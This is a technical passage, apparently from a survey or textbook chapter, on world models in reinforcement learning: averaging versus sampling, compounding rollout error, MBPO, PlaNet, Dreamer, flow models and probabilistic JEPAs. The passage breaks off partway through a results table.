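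Kudashkina and colleagues define a model that separately predicts the probability $\beta$ that the episode ends and the average next state $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ if it does not. The planner multiplies the value of $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ by $1 - \beta$. For one step with a linear value function, this gives the same result as representing the terminal state as a vector of zeros and including it in the average. The two methods differ when the prediction is fed back into the model. In the earlier example of an action that may end the task, averaging in the zeros makes the next input (0.75, 0), which represents three quarters of a ball. With a separate termination probability, the next input is still (1, 0), and the planner keeps 0.75 as a weight.

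Around 2015, most neural networks that predicted video frames minimized the squared error of each pixel, so they produced a blurred average of the possible frames when more than one future was possible. Suppose a white dot moves one pixel left or right at random at each step. The best prediction under squared error is two dots at half brightness. If the network takes this frame as its next input and treats each dot as a fainter white dot, it predicts three dots at 25%, 50% and 25% brightness. After ten steps, the brightest pixel is at about 25%. This blurred frame correctly shows where the dot might be, but it resembles no real frame, so a network trained on real frames may respond to it unpredictably.

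Researchers first sharpened the predictions by training the predictor to fool a second network, which learned to tell real frames from predicted ones. Others built models that draw a random latent variable to select one possible future. Many current systems use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a single sharp frame remains.

### The values of impossible states

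In Dyna, a rollout that reaches an impossible state can also corrupt the values of real states. *Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "hallucinated state" for a simulated state that matches no real one. The agent can never visit such a state, so real experience never corrects its value. That value depends on the starting weights and on how the value function generalizes. The paper proposes that planning fails when it moves the values of real states towards those of simulated ones.

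To test this, they compared four versions of Dyna. Two use a forward model, which predicts the next state, and two use a predecessor model, which predicts the previous state. Each kind of model is used with either one-step updates, which use the value of the next state, or multi-step updates, which add up several rewards before using a value.

| Version | State whose value changes | Value it moves towards |
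|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | each state along the rollout | the next simulated state |
| Forward, multi-step | the real state at the start | the simulated state at the end |
| Backward, one-step | the newly predicted earlier state | the state after it, which may be simulated |
| Backward, multi-step | the newly predicted earlier state | a real state |

The test environment, Borderworld, is a grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in the centre and a border of cells that the agent cannot enter. The agents' model was perfect except that it was deliberately made to predict that moves into the border would succeed. All values started high. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cell beside the border and ten steps from the goal is worth about 0.39. If the neighbouring border cell still has a starting value of 1, the simulated move into it has a target of 0.9, so the agent prefers that move to heading for the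 goal. In the real environment the move leaves the agent where it is, and the border cell's value remains uncorrected.

The first three versions improved briefly and then stopped. The backward multi-step and backward one-step versions both did better than Q-learning without a model. The one-step version always updated towards a real state because it went back only one step. Since all five agents had the same flaw in their models, the direction of the updates explains the difference.

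Jafferjee and colleagues designed Borderworld to provoke the failure, so they also ran three standard tasks, Cartpole, Puddle World and Catcher, with neural-network models trained on squared error and without high starting values. The three versions that update towards simulated states did worse than Q-learning on all three tasks. The other two reached the best policy on Cartpole in about 5,000 real steps, while Q-learning had not matched them after 20,000. Results were less uniform in an expanded version of the study. With a model trained in advance, two of the three versions that update towards simulated states beat Q-learning on Cartpole, and the backward version limited to one step did worse than Q-learning on Puddle World, probably because it spread values too slowly.

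The planted flaw is an ordinary model error, which better training could remove. But an expectation model in a random environment produces impossible states even when it has no error, so more training does not remove them.

### Sample models drift too

A perfect sample model predicts a jump to −1 or +1, and squaring either value gives 1. But learned models always have some error, and each small error shifts the next input. The table shows what happens if the planner keeps squaring after the jump, first with perfect models and then with sample models whose jump is slightly too large.

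| Rollout | After the jump | After 1 squaring | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | −1 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect expectation model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect sample model | −1 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sample model, jump 1% too large | −1.01 or 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.37 |
| Sample model, jump 10% too large | −1.1 or 1.1 | 1.21 | 2.14 | 21.1 |

The expectation model fails because it averages outcomes, and this happens even when the model is perfect. The failure in the last two rows is compounding error, which shrinks as the model improves and disappears in a perfect sample model. A learned expectation model in a random environment has both problems. In a deterministic environment, only compounding error can occur because there is nothing to average.

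How fast errors compound depends on the environment. If the model is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step and the environment multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most $L$, the error after $k$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this never exceeds 0.1 for $L = 0.9$. After 50 steps, it is 0.5 for $L = 1$ and 11.6 for $L = 1.1$. The calculation is optimistic because it keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed, while a real model usually gets worse as its inputs move away from its training data. Diffusion models have the same problem, even though their frames are sharp. For example, *Nano World Models* (2026), which presents a small open implementation of video prediction, reports that errors inevitably accumulate when the model generates frames from its own earlier ones, and that more noise-removal steps per frame reduce them.

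### Training a model on its own outputs

One response is to train the model on the kind of flawed inputs it will receive in a rollout. Erik Talvitie proposed this in 2014 under the name Hallucinated Replay. The model and the environment run side by side with the same actions, and the model learns to predict the environment's next state from its own last prediction. This trains it to correct small errors during a rollout.

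*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) uses a small game called Shooter to show how errors can grow when a model's predictions are fed back into it. The agent moves a spaceship and fires at three targets, earning extra reward for hitting a bullseye that moves back and forth across each target. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, which does not show which way a bullseye is moving. Everything else is predictable, so the model with the lowest possible one-step error gets only the bullseyes wrong. But a sampled image with a misplaced bullseye is unlike any training image, so the next prediction contains more mistakes, and after a few steps whole targets disappear. Another model of the same kind makes identical errors on real images but recovers from flawed ones. The two models have the same one-step error, but only the second is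 useful for planning.

In the experiments, the planner ran 50 random rollouts of 15 steps before each action. With moving bullseyes, standard training failed, while training on the model's own outputs led to a good policy. With fixed bullseyes, which the model could predict perfectly, standard training did better. Talvitie also found that using one model for every step of the rollout could make training unstable. If an early error erases a target, the correct next image still contains it, so the model learns that targets appear from nowhere and makes worse errors in the next round. Using a separate model for each step prevented this, and short training rollouts also helped in practice.

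The method has a more serious weakness in random environments. Suppose a coin is flipped once and then stays as it landed. Even if the model is perfect, its coin and the real one land differently half the time. When the model samples tails and the real coin lands heads, the model is trained to predict that tails turns into heads. Over many examples, it would learn that a coin lying on the table turns over half the time. Talvitie points out that any method that compares sampled rollouts with real ones has this problem, and limits the performance guarantees to deterministic environments and rollout policies that ignore the state.

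### Short rollouts from real states

Another response is to stop the rollout before the errors grow large. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) starts many short rollouts from states in the agent's real experience instead of a few long ones from the beginning of an episode. Its algorithm, MBPO, uses several networks that each output a Gaussian. At each step, MBPO picks one network at random and samples the next state from that network's Gaussian. A standard model-free method then learns from the simulated data.

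Their analysis bounds how far the real return can fall below the one that rollouts of $k$ steps promise. Two of its terms combine, which leaves

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how much the policy has changed since it gathered the data, and $\epsilon_m$ measures how far the model's distribution over next states is from the true one. Longer rollouts shrink the first term and increase the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is tightest at about 11 steps if $\epsilon_m$ is 90% of $\epsilon_\pi$, and at about 70 steps if it is half. A perfect sample model has $\epsilon_m = 0$, so longer rollouts always tighten the bound. For the jump, a perfect expectation model has $\epsilon_m = 1$, the largest possible value, because it puts all its probability on 0, where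 the state never lands.

The bound holds only if $\epsilon_m$ is measured under the current policy. A stricter version, which assumes the worst-case model error under a new policy, is tightest at $k = 0$, when the model isn't used. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how model error grows as the policy changes, and found that it grows more slowly when the model is trained on more data.

On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as the model-free method did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, but one-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these led to worse policies than short ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

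Short rollouts cause a problem when the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model in existing methods with the true dynamics, and the methods failed completely on most of the tasks. With rollouts of $k$ steps, some states can appear only at the last step. Their values are used as targets but never updated, so nothing corrects them if they are too high. Hallucinated values arise through the same mechanism, but here the states are real and the model is perfect.

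Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, continue each rollout until 100 separately trained models disagree too much about the next state. In a target that sums $H$ simulated rewards, the value at the end has a weight of $\gamma^H$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this weight is 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.08 after 256, so long rollouts rely less on untrained values. In most tasks, the longest quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 steps, and in some at least 512. When a stricter limit on disagreement shortened the rollouts, the average score on 12 simulated walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

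These long rollouts depended on layer normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network at every call. In one test, the predicted states began to diverge after about ten steps without it, but stayed bounded with it because the network could move the state only a limited distance per step. The result qualifies MBPO's advice for agents that learn from fixed data but does not overturn it. On mazes with a simulated ant, where the model was hard to learn, the method averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based competitor.

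### Long rollouts in current models

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, measured drift in simulated physics with a fully visible state and no randomness. They trained four kinds of model, gave each 10 real steps, and had it predict the next 90. For a rotating body, the mean squared error ranged from about 0.0000001 for a model that learns equations of motion to 0.084 for a recurrent model. On the tasks they examined more closely, the equation-based model also had low error over short horizons, but its error grew exponentially with the length of the rollout, while the errors of the other three changed less. On the Atari game Pong, the equation-based model had the highest error of the four, eight times that of the diffusion model.

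Models that predict images show a similar pattern. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) runs the same 100 robot-arm actions through three models. Their frames look about equally good at first, but by step 100 one model's frames are severely corrupted. *PAN* (2025) reports that every model it tested lost consistency over long rollouts, and that good single-step predictions did not guarantee stable long rollouts. Most benchmarks would miss this decline because, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), they test only one fixed rollout length.

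For long videos there is often no correct future to compare with. *WorldCycle* (2026) instead uses sequences of movements that end where they began, in loops of 125, 253 and 381 frames. When the camera moves through a still scene, any difference between the matching frames must be accumulated error, but if the scene changes randomly along the way, the frames can differ even when the model is right.

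## How can a model learn to sample outcomes with the right frequencies?

A sample model avoids the errors of averaging only if it produces each outcome about as often as the environment does. Whether it learns to do so depends largely on the training loss. Suppose a machine throws a ball that lands 10 metres away 70% of the time and at 0 metres the other 30%. A network that minimizes squared error learns to output the average, 7 metres, where the ball never lands.

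Under maximum likelihood, the network outputs probabilities, and training adjusts them to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to whatever happened. If it gives 10 metres a probability of $q$ and 0 metres the rest, the average loss is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The average loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.76 at $q = 0.9$ and lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. The network therefore learns both outcomes and how often each occurs. To sample, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs 10 metres if the number is below 0.7.

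For any true distribution $p$ and model distribution $q$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(Y)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, in units called nats. It is 0.61 nats for the ball machine, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

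Training can bring the divergence to zero only if the model's output can express $p$. In the MDN-VJEPA paper, Huang points out that squared error is itself a likelihood loss, for a model that outputs a Gaussian of fixed width:

$$-\ln \mathcal{N}(y;\,\mu,\,\sigma^2 \mathbf{I}) = \frac{\|y-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The network that outputs 7 has learned the best single bell curve of that width for data with two separate outcomes. A full list of outcomes and their probabilities could represent any distribution, but it is usually far too long. In practice, models replace the list with something smaller, and each is limited in some way as a result.

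### Gaussian outputs and ensembles

The simplest replacement is a network that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each feature. Its loss for one feature is

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma$$

A larger $\sigma$ shrinks the first term and raises the second, and their sum is smallest when $\sigma$ equals the true standard deviation. To sample, the planner draws $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and computes $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$.

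For the ball machine, the best Gaussian has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4.6. Only about a fifth of its samples land within a metre of 0 or 10, and a quarter land beyond 10 metres, where no real throw lands. If the model has a separate standard deviation for each feature, the planner draws the features independently, which causes a further error. For example, on the pegboard with one ball, a sample can show both trays filled or neither.

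The predicted standard deviation represents randomness in the outcomes, but the network can get it wrong where data are scarce. PETS, a planning method that Kurtland Chua and colleagues published in 2018, therefore trains several Gaussian networks on different random resamples of the agent's data. Their predictions are similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so the differences between them reflect a lack of data. The planner simulates many paths, choosing a network at random for each prediction, as MBPO does.

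Choosing a new network at every step represents uncertainty about a fixed fact poorly. If the agent does not know whether a floor is slippery, the floor may be slippery at one step of a simulated path and dry at the next. PETS also has a variant that keeps one network for the whole path, so the floor stays the same.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

The mixture density network, which Huang's robot used to get past an obstacle, can put a separate Gaussian on each outcome. Christopher Bishop introduced these networks in 1994 for problems in which, as Huang notes, one input has several plausible outputs. With $K$ components that have weights $\pi_k$, means $\mu_k$ and covariances $\Sigma_k$, the loss is

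$$-\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,\mu_k,\,\Sigma_k)$$

To sample, the planner picks a component with probability $\pi_k$ and then draws from its Gaussian.

Training finds the frequencies through what statisticians call responsibilities. The responsibility of component $k$ for an observed outcome $y$ is the share of the total probability that this component supplied:

$$r_k = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,\mu_k,\,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,\mu_j,\,\Sigma_j)}$$

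Each observation moves a component's mean towards the observed value in proportion to $r_k$, and raises the component's weight if $r_k$ is larger than $\pi_k$. The weights settle when each equals its component's average responsibility. Once one component's mean is at 10 metres and the other's is at 0, the first component has a responsibility of nearly 1 for 70% of the throws, so its weight settles at 0.7.

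In Huang's test, a point jumps to one of two places, with probabilities that depend on where it starts. The mixture's learned probabilities were off by 0.0115 on average. It also estimated the noise around each place to within about 6% and the spread between the places to within about 4%. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had used the same kind of output in 2018, in a recurrent network that predicted a compressed version of the next video frame.

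Training can fail in two ways. First, a Gaussian component can shrink around a single data point. Its peak grows without limit as its width goes to zero, so the likelihood keeps improving while the model gets worse. Huang sets a minimum width to prevent this. Second, one component can take responsibility for all the data while the others do nothing. Huang adds a small penalty for components whose average responsibility falls below a threshold, although the jumping point did not need it because its components had average responsibilities of 0.488 and 0.512.

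No penalty helps when there are more combinations of outcomes than components. A single ball machine needs two components, but twenty independent machines need more than a million. Twenty separate yes-or-no draws would describe the same machines exactly.

### Latent-variable models

To sample an outcome, a latent-variable model first samples a code, a short list of numbers or symbols. A decoder network then turns the code and the agent's memory into the next observation. All the randomness is in the code, so the decoder can be as complex as the observations require. Training is difficult because the data contain observations but no codes.

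Designers solve this with two more distributions. Let $h$ be the agent's memory of the past, $o$ the real next observation and $z$ the code. An encoder takes $h$ and $o$ and outputs the posterior $q(z|h,o)$. The prior $p(z|h)$ predicts the code from the memory alone. During training, the decoder reconstructs the observation from a code drawn from the posterior. During planning there is no next observation to encode, so the code comes from the prior.

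The loss follows from maximum likelihood. The probability of an observation is the average of $p(o|h,z)$ over codes from the prior, which is impractical to estimate for images because almost no random code fits. The trick is to average over codes from the posterior and correct for the switch. Since the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality then gives a lower bound:

$$\ln p(o|h) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(o|h,z)\,p(z|h)}{q(z|h,o)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(o|h,z)] - \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z|h,o)\,\|\,p(z|h)\,]$$

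Training raises the right-hand side. The expectation is high when the decoder reconstructs the observation well, and the divergence is low when the prior predicts the posterior's code.

The prior learns the right frequencies by minimizing the divergence. Suppose the encoder always outputs A for a ball at 10 metres and B for a ball at 0. The divergence is then $-\ln p(\mathrm{A})$ after a long throw and $-\ln p(\mathrm{B})$ after a drop. Its average equals the likelihood loss for the ball machine, so the prior learns a probability of 0.7 for A. With noisier encoders, the average divergence is smallest when the prior equals the average of the posteriors, so the prior still learns how often each code occurs.

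The same term determines what goes into the code. Encoding anything the past already determines adds nothing to this term, because the prior can predict it with certainty. Encoding a chance event adds the event's entropy, so it lowers the total loss only if the decoder gains more than that. Suppose the ball's landing determines whether some pixel values are 0 or 1, and the decoder's loss is half the squared error. Without a code, the best reconstruction of each value is 0.7, at an average loss of 0.105. A code that specifies the landing removes this loss but adds 0.61, so it helps only if the landing affects at least six values. With fewer values, the model can reach a lower loss by leaving the event out, and its decoder then produces a blurred average, as an expectation model would.

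### PlaNet's two-part state

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, used a latent-variable model in an agent called PlaNet, which learned to control simulated robots from camera images. Its recurrent state-space model splits the latent state into a deterministic part $h_t$ and a stochastic part $s_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim p(s_t|h_t)$$

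The function $f$ is a recurrent network with 200 units, and $s_t$ is a vector of 30 numbers sampled from a Gaussian with a separate standard deviation for each number. One decoder predicts the image from $h_t$ and $s_t$, and another predicts the reward. The encoder's information about an image can reach the decoders only through the sampled $s_t$. Otherwise the network could copy the image forward through $h_t$, and the prior would have nothing to learn.

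The deterministic and stochastic parts of the state make up for each other's weaknesses. A purely deterministic state cannot represent several futures, and a planner can exploit its mistakes. A purely stochastic state has trouble retaining information, because every stored fact passes through a random draw at each step. If each draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a stored number, the error's standard deviation reaches about 0.7 after 50 steps. The network could learn to set some standard deviations to zero, but Hafner and colleagues warn that training may not find that solution.

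PlaNet plans without a policy or a value function. Before each action, it draws 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions, simulates each one once in latent space, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then fits a new distribution to the best 100 sequences, repeats this ten times, and takes the first action of the resulting plan. Since the predicted reward depends only on the latent state, the planner never has to generate an image.

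Hafner and colleagues compared the combined state with purely deterministic and purely stochastic states on six tasks, and both parts mattered on all of them. The agent did not learn at all without the stochastic part. With the combined state, PlaNet scored 662 on a running task after 1,000 episodes, while D4PG, a strong model-free method, scored 524 after 100,000. On a finger-spinning task, PlaNet scored 700 and D4PG scored 985.

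The comparison shows that sampling the state helped, but it does not show that accurate frequencies did. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the tasks look random to the agent because the first images do not reveal the full state. They also suggest that the noise from sampling may add a safety margin, since an action sequence has to work despite small disturbances. If the second explanation is right, noise with the wrong frequencies might have helped nearly as much.

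PlaNet's loss trains the prior only one step ahead, so the researchers also tried latent overshooting, which rolls the prior forward several steps and trains the result to match the posterior at the later step. This helped several of the models they tested, but the final version of PlaNet did not need it.

### Codes made of symbols

If the encoder puts long throws in one region of the code space and drops in another, the average of the posteriors has two peaks, and a Gaussian prior cannot match it because it has only one. The planner will then sample codes from between the peaks, which the decoder has rarely received in training.

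*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, replaces the Gaussian with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each. A sample is a vector of 1,024 zeros and ones with a single 1 for each variable, so there are $32^{32}$, or about $10^{48}$, possible codes. An average of categorical distributions is also categorical, so for any one variable the prior can match the average of the posteriors exactly. Categorical codes did better than Gaussian codes on 42 Atari games, did worse on 8 and tied on 5.

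The better fit is one possible reason for this result, and easier training is another. Gradients cannot pass through the choice of a symbol, so DreamerV2 uses a straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the choice were the probabilities. The paper suggests that this may make symbols easier to train, because the estimator ignores a term that would otherwise rescale the gradient.

The prior draws the 32 symbols independently given the memory $h$. If the encoder records the ball's landing in two symbols, independent draws will disagree $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of the time. The loss discourages recording the landing twice, since the penalty is then 1.22 nats instead of 0.61. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the paper on the successor DreamerV3, that training the codes to be predictable lets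 them use a prior with independent symbols.

There are two ways to shrink the divergence. The prior can become more accurate, or the encoder can put less information in the code. The second is easier early in training, when the prior is still poor, so DreamerV2 weights the loss to move the prior faster than the posterior. This beat the standard weighting on 44 games and lost on 6. DreamerV3 separates the two effects into a dynamics loss, which only changes the prior and the memory, and a representation loss with a tenth of the weight, which only changes the encoder's output:

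$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dyn}} = \max(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\,]), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rep}} = \max(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,])$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the distribution that the loss treats as fixed. The maximum switches a loss off once the divergence is below 1 nat, which stops the encoder from discarding useful detail to reduce an already small divergence. PlaNet used a similar threshold of 3 nats.

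The allowance of 1 nat can distort frequencies. Suppose the ball machine is the only source of chance, and the prior gives the long throw a probability of $a$. A long throw changes the prior only if $-\ln a$ is above 1, which means $a$ is below 0.37. A drop changes it only if $a$ is above 0.63. A prior that starts at 0.5 therefore stays there, and one that starts at 0.9 falls past the correct 0.7 and stops at 0.63. In a rich environment, other unpredictable details usually keep the divergence above 1 nat, which removes the distortion. The distortion could matter in a nearly deterministic environment with a few important chance events.

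DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every symbol's probabilities to prevent sudden spikes in the loss. With 32 symbols of 32 classes each, this puts at least one wrong symbol in about 27% of simulated steps, even if the future is certain. The encoder's codes contain the same noise, so the decoder learns to handle an occasional wrong symbol.

With these settings fixed, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* without human data or a curriculum. Its policy learns entirely from simulated sequences of up to 16 steps. Stochastic MuZero instead combines symbolic codes with tree search.

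A stochastic model can help even if the planner never samples from it. Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, train a model to predict the next code from a fixed codebook, with a likelihood loss and sampled codes. When it is time to act, their planner feeds the probability-weighted average of the codes back into the model:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c_{h+1}] = \sum_i \Pr(\hat c_{h+1} = c^{(i)} \,|\, \hat c_h, a_h)\; c^{(i)}$$

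This is an expectation model of the codes. On ten tasks from each of two robot benchmarks, the version trained stochastically did better than an otherwise similar deterministic one. The loss and the sampling both affect training, so at least part of the advantage must come from what the network learns, not from how the planner handles chance.

### Diffusion and flow models

Flow matching, which *EpicWorldModel* uses, is closely related to diffusion and has a simple loss. Let $x_1$ be the real next latent state and $x_0$ a vector of Gaussian noise. Training picks a random $\tau$ between 0 and 1, blends the two vectors, and has a network predict the direction from the noise to the real state:

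$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1, \qquad \text{loss} = \|\,v(x_\tau, \tau) - (x_1 - x_0)\,\|^2$$

To sample, the planner starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves a small step in the direction the network outputs. The network also receives the past observations and the planned actions.

The loss is a squared error, so the network learns an average here too, but of directions instead of outcomes. At the start, when the input is pure noise, the best direction points towards the mean outcome. As $\tau$ grows, the position becomes more informative about which outcome it came from, and the best direction turns towards that outcome. With one feature, paths cannot cross, so for the ball machine the highest 70% of noise values end at 10 metres and the lowest 30% end at 0.

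The sampler needs enough steps for this to happen. The table shows the results for the ball machine, assuming every network is trained perfectly and the outcomes are rescaled to match the spread of the noise.

| Model | Within 1 metre of 0 | Within 1 metre of 10 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real machine | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Single Gaussian | 5% | 14% | 81% |
| Flow, 1 step | 0% | 0% | 100% |
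| Flow, 2 steps | 3% | 43% | 54% |
| Flow, very many small steps | 30% | 70% | 0% |

With one step, every sample lands at exactly 7, so the flow model becomes an expectation model. Two steps separate the outcomes only partly. One version of *EpicWorldModel* learns the average direction over a whole stretch of the path, which in principle allows sampling in a single step. In practice, that version used two network calls per sample, and the ordinary one used up to ten. With ten samples for each candidate plan, the planner makes 20 to 100 calls where a deterministic model needs one.

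A flow or diffusion model can represent outcome distributions of almost any shape, but its samples come without probabilities. The planner has to estimate an event's probability by counting how often it appears in the samples, and ten samples miss a 1% event about 90% of the time. A mixture model can represent the event as a component whose weight is its probability, if it has enough components.

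### Sampling a whole future

A model can sample every step with the right frequencies and still generate a wrong sequence. Suppose a model predicts the next five video frames at once, and an object will move left throughout with probability 0.7 or right throughout with probability 0.3. If the model draws a direction separately for each frame, every frame has the right frequencies, but all five frames agree only $0.7^5 + 0.3^5 \approx 17\%$ of the time. In the other samples, the object jumps from one side to the other.

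Huang fixes this by drawing a single component for the whole sequence. Leaving out the inputs, the two ways to predict $H$ frames are

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{k,h}\,\mathcal{N}(z_h;\mu_{k,h},\Sigma_{k,h}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{h=1}^{H}\mathcal{N}(z_h;\mu_{k,h},\Sigma_{k,h})$$

In the expression that starts with the product, a component is chosen separately for each frame, whereas in the one that starts with the sum, each component is a complete candidate trajectory with probability $\pi_k$. Huang calls this choice of trajectory a trajectory-level mode.

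Huang tested both models on simulated videos in which an object turned down, went straight or turned up. Both produced all three directions at every frame, with probabilities off by less than 0.015 on average, so a test that scored one frame at a time would have rated them about equally. With a separate choice at each frame, however, the direction changed between frames 64% of the time, and 99.6% of the sampled trajectories changed direction at least once. With one choice per trajectory, none did. The energy distance to the true trajectories was 0.62 with separate choices and 0.015 with one choice.

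A model that predicts one step at a time can also keep its futures consistent by using each sampled outcome as part of its next input. In PlaNet and Dreamer, the sampled code enters the memory $h$, so an object that has turned left can keep moving left. This works only if the memory retains the turn.

A model can also predict several steps ahead either directly or by repeating one-step predictions, and the two methods should give the same distribution. Huang added a penalty for disagreement between them, which reduced the disagreement by about 16% in one experiment and 22% in the robot task. But in the robot task, the average error in the probability of each route rose from 0.016 to 0.054, so the predictions agreed more closely while becoming less accurate.

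### The dispute over joint-embedding predictors

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a learned representation of the future without reconstructing an image. An encoder turns observations into vectors, and a predictor learns to output the vector for the next observation. Yann LeCun proposed the design in 2022 as a basis for agents that plan. Most versions use a deterministic predictor that minimizes squared error or a similar loss, and in 2026 several groups argued that this is a mistake.

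Deterministic prediction is easier to justify in a JEPA than in a network that predicts fixed features, because a JEPA's encoder is learned and can leave out details that no one could predict, such as the movement of leaves. The future may then be close to deterministic in the representation even though the pixels are random. But the encoder may also leave out a chance event that matters, such as where the ball lands. In the extreme case, it maps every observation to the same vector, which makes prediction perfect but useless, so JEPAs need extra safeguards against this collapse.

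Deterministic predictors have also worked in practice. In the VJEPA paper, which argues for a probabilistic version, Huang acknowledges that planning with deterministic JEPAs can match or beat models that reconstruct observations, particularly when rewards are sparse or missing. Huang also acknowledges that one deterministic JEPA controlled real robots on new tasks without further training, but objects that these models don't represent uncertainty or guarantee that their representations contain what a planner needs. VJEPA outputs a distribution over the next representation. In a small simulated test, it ignored strong irrelevant noise that made models trained to reconstruct observations fail. That result supports predicting representations instead of observations more than it supports predicting distributions.

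Song, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Branch-JEPA*, give the predictor several outputs instead of one. Their model returns $K$ possible next representations $x_k$ with probabilities $\pi_k$, and a shared decoder turns each into a trajectory. One way to train it updates only the output closest to what happened. The other scores the whole set with the energy score:

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,\|x_k - y\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k,l}\pi_k\pi_l\,\|x_k - x_l\|$$

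The first sum is the average distance between the model's outputs and the outcome $y$, and the second lowers the score when the outputs are more spread out. Like likelihood, this score is best on average when the model's frequencies are right. For the ball machine, with outputs at 0 and 10 and a weight of $q$ on 10, the average score is $7 - 14q + 10q^2$, which is lowest at the true frequency, $q = 0.7$.

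Song and colleagues tested the model on about 25,000 real traffic scenes, predicting six seconds of movement from the previous five. With six outputs, its average energy score was 2.08 (lower is better), compared with 2.84 for a deterministic JEPA of nearly equal size and 2.38 for a mixture density network. A model with a single predicted representation and six decoder outputs scored 2.11, so most of the gain came from having several outputs. Fixing all six probabilities at one sixth worsened the score only slightly, to 2.10. Even with equal probabilities, the model can express frequencies by placing more outputs on likelier futures. For example, placing four of the six outputs at 10 metres gives the long throw a probability of 67%.

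Song and colleagues' results on mazes are more mixed. In a maze with teleporters, Branch-JEPA's predictions contained a valid route 19.2% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the mixture and 3.5% for the deterministic model. But the deterministic model's predicted transitions were valid more often, at 62–90%, compared with 49–56% for Branch-JEPA and 14–21% for the mixture. Song and colleagues did not test whether any of these models helps an agent act.

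Their comparison also used only the centres of the mixture's components and ignored the spread around them. On Huang's robot task, where that spread matters, a mixture came much closer to the true distribution than a model with a fixed set of paths. The mixture's energy distance was 0.003, compared with 0.021 for the fixed set. Each group found that its own form of output did better on a test that suited it.

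*EpicWorldModel* does test planning, comparing a flow model with LeWorldModel, a deterministic JEPA. In a large maze with a limited view, the flow model reached the goal 86% of the time and LeWorldModel 64.5%. Giving LeWorldModel's planner 20 times as many candidate plans raised its success rate only to 74%, so differences in planning computation do not explain the whole gap. On a car-racing task, the flow model succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 16%. In a maze with a simulated ant and a task with a robot arm, it did about as well as the deterministic models.

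A simulated kitchen task, in which a robot has to find an object such as a fridge, separates the effect of sampling from that of exploration. The planner normally scores each plan by the average squared distance between its ten sampled endings and the goal, with lower scores being better. This average equals the squared distance from the mean ending to the goal plus the variance of the samples, so the planner avoids uncertain plans. An optional bonus for variance instead steers the planner towards places the model cannot yet predict. The table gives the number of successful episodes, with the deterministic model for comparison.

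| Share of the goal visible at the start | Episodes | LeWorldModel | Samples, no bonus | Samples with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 50–80% | 7 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
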